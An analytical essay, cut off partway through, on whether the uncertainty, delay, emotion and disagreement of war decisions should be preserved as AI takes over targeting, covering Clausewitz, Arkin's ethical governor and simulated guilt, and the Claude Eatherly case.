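# Whether the messiness of war should be preserved as a source of ethical decision-making

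## What the messiness of war is and what automation changes

Decisions to use force in war have usually been slow, uncertain and hard on the people who make them. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and propose attacks, which removes some of that difficulty. Some writers on military ethics hold that the difficulty restrains killing and that armies should deliberately keep part of it. Others hold that it causes many of the wrongful deaths in war and want machines to remove as much of it as possible.

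Arthur Holland Michel (2023), in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, imagined two such decisions in near-future wars. In the first, a soldier is on a rooftop in a city his unit is fighting through block by block. Fresh laundry hangs from the balconies opposite. As his team starts across open ground below, his computerised gunsight draws a red box around a figure in a window who seems about to shoot. He has no clear view, but he knows from experience that the gunsight picks up signs he would miss, so he aims at the box and gets ready to fire. In the second, a chatbot alerts a commander that a truck has entered a city block where the enemy may be preparing rocket launches. It has already advised an artillery unit to take aim. It lists no civilian buildings nearby, but nobody has yet checked this by hand. Drone video shows the truck backing into a narrow passage. The chance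 to hit it is about to pass, and the commander must decide whether to press a single button marked "approve fire order".

The screens don't show whether the figure is a child or a sniper. Holland Michel goes on to suppose that it might be a child, and that the truck might be bringing pails of water to a house. But if the figure is a sniper, a moment's doubt on the roof could get the soldier's teammates killed.

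Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has written about people and machines for four decades, told Holland Michel that the terms of such decisions are "irreducibly qualitative". The soldier has to know what laundry at a window means (presumably that people still live there) while wanting his teammates to survive. Human judgment, she said, happens in an open world. In the AI Now Institute's recorded conversation *What Is AI?*, she said that robots, by contrast, have succeeded where engineers have in effect closed the world around them, as on an assembly line or in an Amazon warehouse, and that even there people fill the gaps. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023), she places the Pentagon's hope for complete, real-time "situational awareness" in the same history of closed-world thinking. She also thinks that moral responsibility comes from the act of judging.

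Her claim about responsibility does not depend on her claim about judgment, and it is harder to dismiss. People do not necessarily make qualitative decisions well, since an exhausted soldier may misread the laundry too. But a commander who presses "approve" on a recommendation he or she cannot check has hardly judged anything, and will still answer for the result. M.C. Elish, a scholar whom Holland Michel cites, calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because that person takes the blame and shields the rest of the chain of command from it.

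### Friction and uncertainty in Clausewitz

The idea that war resists calculation is much older than computers. In *On War*, his early nineteenth-century treatise, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called this friction. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares a commander to a traveller who expects two easy stages at the end of the day and then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. Some friction is bad luck, as when fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Much of it comes from people, because an army looks like a machine but consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion make it worse.

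Clausewitz estimated that three-quarters of what a commander must take into account is more or less hidden. New information does not always help. Because reports arrive bit by bit, a commander can know more than an hour ago and be less sure what to do. This matters for any army that hopes to remove doubt by adding sensors. In the closing chapter of the first book, Clausewitz groups danger, exertion, poor information and friction together as "general friction", and the only remedy he names is experience of war. He compares the experienced soldier to someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room.

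People who write about military AI now use "friction" to mean whatever slows or complicates a decision to use force, and some of them find moral value in it. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on American targeting software, argues that judgment forms through friction, and that when an army compresses the time for a decision, the friction remains but people stop noticing it. Clausewitz supports part of this, since he thought that officers acquire judgment by working through difficulty and that peacetime exercises should include some for that reason. But by judgment he meant skill at winning. He wanted generals to know friction so that they could overcome it where possible, and he nowhere suggests in these chapters that it protects civilians. He also observed that soldiers who begin a battle with no personal hatred come to want revenge on whoever is shooting at them, even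 though the shooters are only obeying orders. His account of friction therefore does not show, without further argument, that friction leads to moral restraint.

### The steps of an attack and the law that governs it

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result a kill chain. By the 1990s, the US Air Force used a version with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Militaries can use software at any step. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally decides, and both of Holland Michel's scenes contain one. An autonomous weapon, after someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two can differ little in practice. Fire Weaver, a product of the Israeli company Rafael, finds enemy positions, picks the unit best placed to fire and puts a crosshair in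 that unit's sights. In one company video that Holland Michel describes, the human's part is to choose between "Approve" and "Abort".

The law of war imposes three duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to do civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require them to verify the target beforehand, choose means that limit the harm, and call the attack off if the facts turn out differently. Distinction is largely a question of fact, though often one that nobody can answer from the air. Proportionality requires people to weigh lives against military gain with no common unit for the two, and Suchman's phrase fits best here. Faster kill chains remove the time that precautions need.

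### The four parts of messiness

"Messiness" covers four things that usually occur together in war: uncertainty, labour and delay, emotional weight, and disagreement among the people involved. Automation affects each differently.

The loss of labour and delay is the easiest to measure. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a later series of US Army exercises, 20 soldiers handled the same volume with Maven, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. The Ukrainian program GIS Arta, which pairs Russian targets with the artillery best placed to hit them, reportedly cut the time between detecting a target and shelling it from 20 minutes to one. Gregory Allen, who helped to write the Pentagon's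 AI policies, told Holland Michel that GIS Arta is "just traditional software", so removing delay doesn't require machine learning. Autonomous weapons need no human work between activation and attack. Some of the labour moves to other tasks, however. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the institutions that military AI needs, argues that cheaper machine prediction makes good data and human judgment about goals more valuable.

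Automation can reduce some uncertainty, as when a satellite spots a truck. But *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that combat involves more than risk, where one assigns probabilities to known variables. Often nobody knows which variables matter, and a system that predicts from past cases is little help then. Software may also hide the doubt that remains, since a red box around a target looks just as definite when the evidence is weak. PowerPoint slides hid doubt in a similar way in 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo. American analysts worked out the location of a Yugoslav government office from a street address and three outdated maps, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three journalists. *Artificial Bureaucracy*, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, recounts that the reviewers had each relied on the previous check, so one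 error looked like several confirmations.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that digital targeting aims to minimise friction and leaves out whatever sensors cannot measure, including why the enemy fights. They borrow a comparison with a watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. Autonomous weapons create a different kind of uncertainty, because the person who activates one may not know exactly whom or what it will attack.

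Emotional weight is the dread, pity, guilt or doubt a person feels about a decision to kill or to risk lives, both before and after the act. Clausewitz asked who could decide on a great battle without feeling its danger and responsibility. A decision-support system formally leaves this weight in place, because a person still approves the strike. That person may feel little when making one decision every 72 seconds, though the rate alone cannot establish this. An autonomous weapon removes the feeling that comes with choosing a particular victim, since no person makes that choice. The people who launched it may still feel something afterwards, and may even suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

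Disagreement gets less attention than other parts of war's messiness, although the evidence for its value is fairly concrete. During the 2003 invasion, British officers led some of the shifts in the coalition's air operations centre. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied targeting there, found that American leaders pressed ahead while the British methodically reconsidered the risks before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. Artificial Bureaucracy treats this as proof that the delay, which reformers later called latency, was catching mistakes. That may be right, but the British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the disagreement. Decision-support systems reduce disagreement by reducing the staff, since 20 people have fewer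 chances to object than 2,000. With an autonomous weapon, people can disagree only before activation, when there is not yet a particular target to disagree about.

### The reduction view and the preservation view

The reduction view holds that messiness mostly causes error and cruelty, and that armies should reduce it, using automation where that works. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics of these weapons compare machines with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who perceives accurately, reasons well, feels no destructive emotion and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that bias, negative emotion and the limits of the body distort human decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. The roboticist Ron Arkin has made a related case for machines that would never be angry, scared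 or vengeful. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes the writer Paul Scharre's summary of that case in order to oppose it. The reduction view requires only that machines be less bad than frightened people, not that they be wise. It also doesn't depend on the belief that better data can turn war into an optimisation problem, which Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, counts among the unhelpful extremes of the debate.

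Defenders of the preservation view argue that some of this messiness serves ethical ends and that armies should deliberately keep it. They say that delay gives people time to notice a mistake, that dread and pity make them look for a reason to hold fire, and that having to persuade a colleague exposes weak evidence. They also fear moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice when machines take over the decisions that trained it. They doubt that a person beside a fast machine is much of a safeguard, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Their proposals are often modest, such as deliberate delay, a step in software or procedure that makes a person stop, check or justify. Courtney Bowman of Palantir calls such steps "engineered inefficiencies". The two camps are still arguing with each other, and *On the Pitfalls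 of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) replies to Heller in the journal that published his article.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two claims in favor of messiness. The instrumental claim is that messiness leads to better decisions, with fewer wrongful deaths. The intrinsic claim is that killing without difficulty is wrong even if the results are better. Evidence about deaths could refute the first claim but not the second. Holland Michel comes close to the intrinsic claim when he wonders whether anybody should choose the time and manner of a person's death the way one hails an Uber. Asking people whether they would accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than any human force would and never missed a lawful target can show which claim they hold, because a person with only instrumental reasons would have to accept it.

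Many people share the intuition behind the intrinsic claim, but it is hard to explain. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, notes that many people find killing by machine grotesque, but that critics have struggled to say why it should matter to a combatant whether a machine or a human being kills him. It also asks whether the objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-distance weapons under human guidance. The question is awkward because a gunner who shells a map reference cannot see his victims either, yet few people want to ban artillery. Another objection is that, if the machine would kill fewer civilians, keeping the difficulty for its own sake means that some people die so that others may kill with a proper sense of what they are doing. The instrumental claim avoids this objection, but whether it holds depends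 on the facts.

Some parts of war's messiness can be preserved while others are reduced. An officer could want every available sensor to reduce uncertainty and still insist that two people argue about each strike. Another might move the decision far from the front to spare the operator from fear, then add a waiting period there, where delay does less harm. Even emotional weight need not be kept or removed as a whole, though whether a measure that calms fear and anger also dulls pity is an empirical question.

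### Reluctance and discernment

Anyone who makes the instrumental claim needs to say what "better decisions" means. Messiness could make people more reluctant, so that they approve fewer strikes of every kind, or more discerning, so that they tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more accurately. An example with invented numbers shows how much these effects differ. Suppose a decision-support system flags 1,000 people as enemy fighters, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are civilians, and a reviewer approves or rejects each name.

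| Reviewer | Fighters approved, of 900 | Civilians approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 855 (95%) | 60 (60%) |
| More reluctant, equally skilled | 630 (70%) | 19 (19%) |
| More discerning | 855 (95%) | 20 (20%) |

"Equally skilled" has an exact meaning here, which comes from signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty. Assume that the evidence about each person adds up to a score. Fighters score higher on average than civilians, but the scores overlap, and both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The reviewer approves everyone above a certain bar. Skill is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which one can recover from the approval rates:

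d′ = z(share of fighters approved) − z(share of civilians approved)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The hurried reviewer gets 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. The reluctant reviewer gets 0.52 + 0.88, also about 1.4. These two people see the evidence equally well and have put the bar in different places, the hurried one a quarter of a standard deviation below the average civilian and the reluctant one almost nine-tenths above. The discerning reviewer scores about 2.5, and so really does see more.

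The reluctant reviewer spares 41 more civilians than the hurried one, and the discerning reviewer spares 40 more. But the reluctant reviewer also passes over 225 more fighters, between five and six for every additional civilian spared, and those fighters may go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. The discerning reviewer passes over no more fighters than the hurried one. Someone who gives civilian lives enough weight may think the reluctant reviewer's trade-off worthwhile, and on the intrinsic claim, fewer killings of any kind might count in its favour. However, an army could get that reluctance without any anguish or argument, simply by raising the score its software requires before flagging anyone.

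A finding that slower or more troubled reviewers approved fewer civilians as targets is not enough to support the preservation view. We also need to know how often the same reviewers approved lawful targets in comparable cases. For example, the clean record of the British-led shifts in 2003 could reflect better judgment or simply fewer strikes. Knowing how many lawful targets they let go would help to decide between these explanations.

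Rates can also mislead when the number of decisions changes. If faster software makes the list four times as long, with the same mix of fighters and civilians, the discerning reviewer approves 80 civilians, which is more than the hurried reviewer approved from the shorter list.

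## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and the case for removing emotion

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has tried to turn the reduction view into working software. In 2006 he proposed a project on lethal robots to the US Army Research Office. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he received $300,000 over three years to survey people in the military, robotics and public policy, design a system and build a prototype. He calls the central part of the design an ethical governor. He argues that robots with such software could one day treat civilians better than soldiers do.

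### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a window is armed has a strong reason to shoot, because waiting may cost him his life. A robot has no life to protect. A commander could have it wait, move closer or draw fire until the doubt was gone, and would lose only a machine if the figure turned out to be a sniper. (This helps less when the sniper is aiming at other soldiers, as in Holland Michel's rooftop scene.)

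In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists this first among six reasons to expect better conduct from robots. They would feel no anger, fear or frustration. They could avoid the human tendency under stress to distort new information to fit existing beliefs, which has contributed to some well-known errors by military crews. Their sensors could see through walls, and they could combine reports from many sources faster than any person. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their misconduct, and its presence might deter some of it.

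Arkin offered these as predictions, and he does not expect robots to be perfect. He is convinced only that they "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". How high a bar that sets depends on how well soldiers behave, so his case needs evidence about their conduct.

Arkin's argument also has to support autonomy in particular, and some of his six reasons do not. A remotely piloted aircraft has no life to lose either, and better sensors would help a human pilot too. The machine's speed and lack of emotion are the main reasons for taking the person out of the decision.

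### What the Army's survey of troops in Iraq found

For recent evidence, Arkin relies on the fourth report of the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It also interviewed commanders and held focus groups. MHAT IV was the first of these assessments to include questions about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The table combines figures that Arkin quotes with figures on torture from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

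| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Losing a team member was also associated with more ethical violations. The Sun Journal reported that 62% of soldiers and 66% of marines knew someone who had been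 seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their own team.

These are self-reports, and people who have kicked a prisoner or wrecked a house have reason to hide it, so 10% is probably too low. The answers about attitudes are harder to interpret. A marine who won't say that noncombatants deserve respect may still obey the rules, and those who "did not agree" that they would report a comrade presumably include some who were undecided. The survey also did not measure wrongful killing, and kicking a civilian may have different causes from misidentifying one through a gunsight.

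A single survey also cannot show that anger caused the mistreatment. Heavy combat makes troops angry and also brings them into more tense encounters with civilians, and someone who has beaten a civilian may be angrier afterwards. Even if anger did cause the whole difference, it might not explain most of the mistreatment. If a quarter of the troops were angry (an invented share) and anger doubled the rate, an overall rate of 10% would mean 16% among the angry and 8% among everybody else. On these assumptions, troops who were not especially angry committed most of the mistreatment, and removing all the anger would lower the overall rate only to 8%. A robot would not beat civilians unless somebody built it to, but that is an advantage of replacing soldiers and is little evidence of how much wrongdoing emotion explains.

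Some emotions also restrain people. In a section on human failings in battle, Arkin includes the reluctance of soldiers to shoot. He cites S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at such figures. If the figures are even roughly right, a reluctance that armies regard as a defect kept many people alive, although nearly all of them were lawful targets. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing", in which distance and technology let people kill without regret. He recommends machines that feel nothing despite fearing this numbness in drone pilots, because he argues that something other than feeling must restrain the machine.

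### How the governor decides whether to fire

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin's team designed it as a bottleneck, so that every lethal action must pass a second check before the robot fires. Even this attempt to remove human messiness therefore adds a step that slows the machine a little.

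The programmers write each rule as a record containing a plain-language description, the rule's source, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. Rules are either prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire), or obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition protects cultural property, and its formula is true when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Any prohibition whose formula is true blocks the attack.

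The procedure runs as follows:

1. Nothing lethal can happen unless someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has assumed responsibility.
2. The software turns sensor readings and outside intelligence into statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a medical facility.
3. If the identification of the target falls below a set level of certainty, the robot holds fire. It may manoeuvre to get better evidence.
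4. The software checks every active prohibition. If any applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot instead calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
5. It then checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, the robot holds fire.
6. Finally, it searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds fire.

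In the team's notation, ρ is an action the robot proposes. If ρ is an unethical lethal action, the governor replaces it with a permissible alternative or with ∅, meaning no action. The fifth step makes the robot stricter than the law, since legal permission alone is never enough for it to fire. But that step also lets whoever writes the robot's orders decide what it must attack.

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation, using a program called MissionLab. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. Its control software generates a command to strike, but the governor blocks it because the funeral is in a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark.

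The result seems humane, but it did not depend on the funeral. The landmark rule would not have protected the mourners if they had been walking down a road a mile away, still inside the zone. The rule is also broader than the law it encodes, which protects cultural property but gives no general immunity to soldiers near it. A person looking at the same picture might hold fire out of respect for the dead, or because families come to funerals.

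Another scenario put an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and selected one that might kill the people in the taxi. On the designers' scale, the target was important enough to allow limited civilian harm. A human officer might have made the same choice, but the software applied a table that people had filled in beforehand with hypothetical values, rather than working out what the people in the taxi were worth against the convoy.

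In both scenarios the simulation had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume accurate identification, and that in most real situations it was "beyond the state-of-the-art" when they wrote. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, but recognising a rifle still doesn't establish whether the man holding it is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. The assumption matters a great deal for the reduction view because discernment comes almost entirely from the third step, which the researchers took for granted in their tests. The certainty threshold in that step only determines how reluctant the robot is to fire.

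People can override the governor as well as program it. An operator might stop an attack that the governor would allow or, more troublingly, permit one that it would block. Each rule has its own switch, and changing the rules that encode the law of war requires two-key approval, so no one can do it alone. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2016) describe a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission and discuss the consequences of overrides. These arrangements preserve some room for people to disagree and should leave a record of who approved what, but they cannot ensure that the second key-holder will refuse a bad change.

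### A robot that simulates guilt

The governor acts before an attack. A second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards by changing a number that the team calls guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the harm it observes with the harm it predicted, counting friendly casualties, civilian casualties and damage to civilian property. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the number goes up. It can also go up when human operators criticise the robot. The formula, adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty, is

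guilt added = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted total of the harm (plus an adjustment by the operator), θ is a threshold fixed before the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important.

During a mission, the total never goes down unless an operator intervenes. Each time the total passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it switches off all of them, and the robot can only scout or watch until people have reviewed what happened. Operators can lift this restriction if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

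The team also tested this in simulation. In the scenario, a robot helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It predicts no civilian harm and bombs an enemy unit. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects heavy damage to a nearby building, so its guilt value rises. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and offered the scenario only as proof of concept.

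Arkin concedes that guilt is useful, but he holds that a machine can get the same results without feeling it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he writes that he firmly believes moral behaviour involves moral emotions, and he cites research in which guilt leads people to make constructive changes. His team adds that the robot does not feel anything. Anyone who values guilt only for its results should have no objection in principle if the substitute is good enough, but a rising number cannot replace guilt for those who think it has intrinsic value.

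The adaptor may be better than human guilt in one respect. A pilot who has killed two civilians by mistake can tell himself it was bad luck and fly again that afternoon, whereas a robot over its limit is locked out until someone reviews the case. But the adaptor responds mainly to unexpected harm. If the robot predicts five civilian deaths and causes five, the comparison adds no guilt, although a person might be haunted by those deaths. The adaptor also doesn't identify why a prediction failed. If the sensors missed a family in a house, switching off the bombs limits the damage from the next mistake but doesn't help the robot detect the next family.

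The factor a is harder to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike has β = 60 and θ = 10, and that the robot loses its bombs when guilt passes 30. On an ordinary mission with a = 0.75, one such strike adds 37.5, so the robot loses its bombs. On an important mission with a = 0.25, each strike adds only 12.5, so the robot keeps its bombs until it has made the same mistake three times. The restraint is therefore weakest on the missions where commanders will press hardest for results. People may well excuse more in a cause they think important, but a reformer might have wanted to leave that human habit out.

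The adaptor does not simulate compassion. Arkin and colleagues reply that the law of war already contains much of it, in its protection of civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys the law in effect shows compassion. But the law allows a good deal that compassion might not. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy, but may also decide to let him sleep. Heller, the legal scholar whose attack on the idealised soldier was one statement of the reduction view, thinks that compassion is irrelevant to legal compliance, that it sometimes leads to bad outcomes, and that anger and stress do far more harm than compassion prevents. He may be right about the balance, but the evidence is lopsided, because it is much harder to count the shots that pity prevented than to ask troops in a survey whom they have hit.

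### Flawed humans and needless risk

Heller also responds to the complaint that machines should not decide who dies. He argues that the people who set an autonomous weapon's targeting rules make that decision, and the weapon only carries it out. This helps the reduction view, since people writing rules in an office are less likely to be terrified or vengeful than people under fire. It also means that any human bias in the rules can be repeated in every weapon that runs them.

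Heller's comparison has a weakness like the one he finds in his opponents' arguments, because he compares today's soldiers with the machines he expects in the future. He says it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than soldiers do, but Schwarz and Renic, among others, dispute the reasoning behind this forecast. A fair test would compare the errors of actual soldiers and an actual system in the same conditions. Heller concedes that autonomous weapons could make it easier for democracies to go to war, and he calls this the most persuasive objection to them. He even thinks critics understate it, because fewer civilian deaths would make going to war still less politically damaging. But he observes that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

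Another argument for removing people from combat is that it protects soldiers. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, roughly that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger it could avoid. On this principle, a military must use a drone instead of a crewed aircraft if the drone can do the job without a significant loss of capability. Strawser did not apply the principle to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override it. Erich Riesen applies it to them in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He argues that a state should also spare its soldiers the risk of trauma, guilt and blame if a machine would be equally effective. In his view, the machine need only obey the law of war as well as the average human-controlled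 system does.

To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. Either a single commander decides, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders votes in secret. Even if both are equally likely to choose correctly, he prefers the panel, because its members would share the blame for a mistake. He thinks that the badness of blame, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. If the badness were the square of the amount, for example, one person carrying 11 units of blame would suffer a badness of 121, while 11 people carrying one unit each would suffer a total of 11. He argues that an autonomous weapon likewise spreads blame among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

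Many people would prefer the panel, but perhaps for a different reason. Eleven people hearing a case can catch each other's mistakes, and that is hard to ignore even when Riesen stipulates that it makes no difference. His panel also involves much of the labour and disagreement that defenders of preservation want to keep, and an autonomous weapon has nothing like it at the moment of attack. Riesen grants that spreading responsibility might lead drone pilots to kill more people unjustly, but replies that it cannot affect an autonomous weapon. He is right about the weapon, but spreading responsibility could still affect the officers who deploy it and the companies that sell it, since each would have a little less to fear from a mistake.

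Still, his concern for soldiers is well founded. Filler notes that remote operators, despite their distance, often watch their targets for long periods and see the results in high definition, which exposes them to moral injury. It seems callous to insist that a young drone pilot suffer so that her commanders will take killing seriously, particularly if they still do not. If someone has to bear the emotional weight, it would be fairer for it to fall on the people who choose the war and set the rules.

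Filler argues that a commander who refuses an AI tool that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may have dirty hands, because the people the tool would have saved die for the sake of the commander's moral safety. He does not follow Arkin, though. He thinks the claim of machine superiority "mistakes consistency for morality", and he warns that technologies meant to remove guilt and hesitation may also remove the friction that prevents atrocity. Defenders of the preservation view should still accept his point that refusing the machine is also a choice with victims. They cannot treat a slower human process as innocent because of its slowness if it kills more people.

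Filler describes the rejected tool as more precise but "less proven", yet a commander needs proof to know that it is more precise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the existing process kills 10 civilians in every 100 strikes, and that the new tool would kill 5 if it works as it did in testing but 25 if conditions differ. The commander must then be more than 75% confident that the tests apply before the tool can be expected to save lives. Filler describes how this confidence can be misplaced, as when software trained in cities flags ordinary rural behaviour as hostile. An army could run the tool alongside its human staff for some months, without acting on its output, and compare the two. Until an army has done so, it is hard to call refusing the tool a case of dirty hands.

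### Atrocities that institutions order or tolerate

All these arguments treat wrongful killing mainly as a failure by the people carrying out an attack. In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for Article 36, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, Dawes (2022) objects that atrocities usually come from systems. The perpetrators tend to be ordinary people whose institutions have trained them, step by step, to regard the enemy as inferior and to overcome their inhibitions. Autonomous weapons come from the same institutions and, he writes, "will be programmed and reprogrammed by people". An army that teaches its soldiers to see every young man in a district as a threat can put that assumption into software, which will apply it even though it feels no anger.

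Arkin's own evidence supports much of this. The causes of war crimes he lists include revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing, but also poor training, unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count. Commanders would be able to pass that pressure on to a robot, through its list of obligations, as easily as to a platoon. In MHAT IV, just under 10% of troops said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and a third of marines did not agree that their officers and NCOs had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin also lists reasons people kill civilians in war, among them ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and military advantage. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but commanders who think this way could still use a robot to kill civilians.

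Dawes goes too far if he means that passion hardly matters. Anger was still linked to mistreatment in the survey, even if the cause is uncertain, and a system can produce atrocities partly by making frightened people angry. He also claims, without giving figures, that most harm to civilians comes from mistakes and from collateral damage that armies have learned to accept. If he is right, removing anger would save fewer people than Arkin supposes, but better identification and the search for less harmful ways to strike could save more. The objection therefore weakens the argument from emotion more than the argument for accuracy.

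A defender of the governor could argue that it is the right remedy for criminal orders, since a robot programmed with the law would refuse them. An army that installed it in good faith and gave an independent body control of its settings might well benefit. But nearly every protective setting is adjustable: the certainty required before firing, the civilian harm allowed for each class of target, the level of guilt at which weapons switch off, and the rules themselves. Two armies could therefore field the same governor and behave quite differently, and governments that plan atrocities are the most likely to change the settings. Communications of the ACM also reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use Arkin's system.

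Such governments have so far needed many people to carry out their plans. Soldiers refuse criminal orders far less often than one would hope, and the German reserve policemen whom the historian Christopher Browning called "ordinary men" mostly shot when ordered to. Still, a few refused, and others could later testify. Changing the settings on a fleet of autonomous weapons would need far fewer people.

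## Claude Eatherly's guilt and the case against dispassionate killing

Needing many people to carry out a killing protects victims only if some of those people have a conscience about it. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) open their case against autonomous weapons with Claude Eatherly, who apparently had such a conscience. Eatherly, a 26-year-old Texan, flew the weather plane over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. He radioed that the sky was clear enough for the *Enola Gay* to drop the atomic bomb, then flew back to base.

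After the war, Eatherly forged a cheque, broke into post offices, held up small shops and at least once fled without the money. He tried to kill himself and spent years in and out of a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Harrington (2020), in *The Hiroshima Pilot Who Became a Symbol of Antinuclear Protest*, reports that his psychiatrist told a court that Eatherly felt guilty about Hiroshima and wanted punishment. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity.

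Günther Anders, a German philosopher living in Vienna, read about Eatherly's case in a magazine and wrote to him in June 1959. That letter opens Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1962). Anders argued that modern technology lets people take part, "like screws in a machine", in acts whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and so become "guiltlessly guilty". He wrote that nobody could repent of 200,000 deaths in proportion to their number, but it consoled him that Eatherly kept trying and failing. He saw Eatherly's odd crimes as acts of despair by a man whose country insisted on calling him a hero. With Anders's encouragement, Eatherly wrote to the people of Hiroshima to ask forgiveness, and thirty young women scarred by the bomb replied that they thought of him as a victim of war too.

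### Doubts about Eatherly's guilt

The journalist William Bradford Huie went through the military records, interviewed Eatherly's family and friends, and came to doubt nearly all of this. According to Time's *Atom-Age Martyr*, a review of Huie's book, Eatherly never saw the explosion, and his crew mates remembered him being annoyed that others had got the glory. The Air Force had eased him out for cheating on an exam. His wife said he slept soundly, contrary to the legend that he woke from nightmares and screamed about children.

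A second journalist, Ronnie Dugger, knew Eatherly personally and attributed his peace campaigning to both vanity and real concern. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case*, which reviews the letters and both journalists' books, found Anders demonstrably wrong about Eatherly and Huie too eager to convict him. The reviewer thought Dugger had mostly refuted the charge that Eatherly committed crimes to get attention. Neither journalist doubted that Eatherly had been mentally ill at times.

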